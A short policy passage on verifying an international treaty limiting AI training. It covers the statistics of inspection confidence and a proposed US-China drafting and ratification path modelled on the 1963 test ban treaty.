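Inspectors would have to find 29 test violations in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they catch at least 90 per cent, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. A single publicised visit would therefore prove very little. Even 29 successes would show only that the methods work at a site the host has opened, not that inspectors could find a hidden site.

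The United States and China would have to write the training limits largely between themselves, as three nuclear powers did with the 1963 test ban treaty, but without keeping a permanent veto over changes. They could present the text to the G20 and then ask the General Assembly to open it to every state. After signing, the US Senate would have to consent to ratification, and the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress would have to approve it. The clearest evidence that the protocol works would be a company cancelling or redesigning a training run that it had the money and chips to complete, since even a ratified limit might be so high that no developer was near it.
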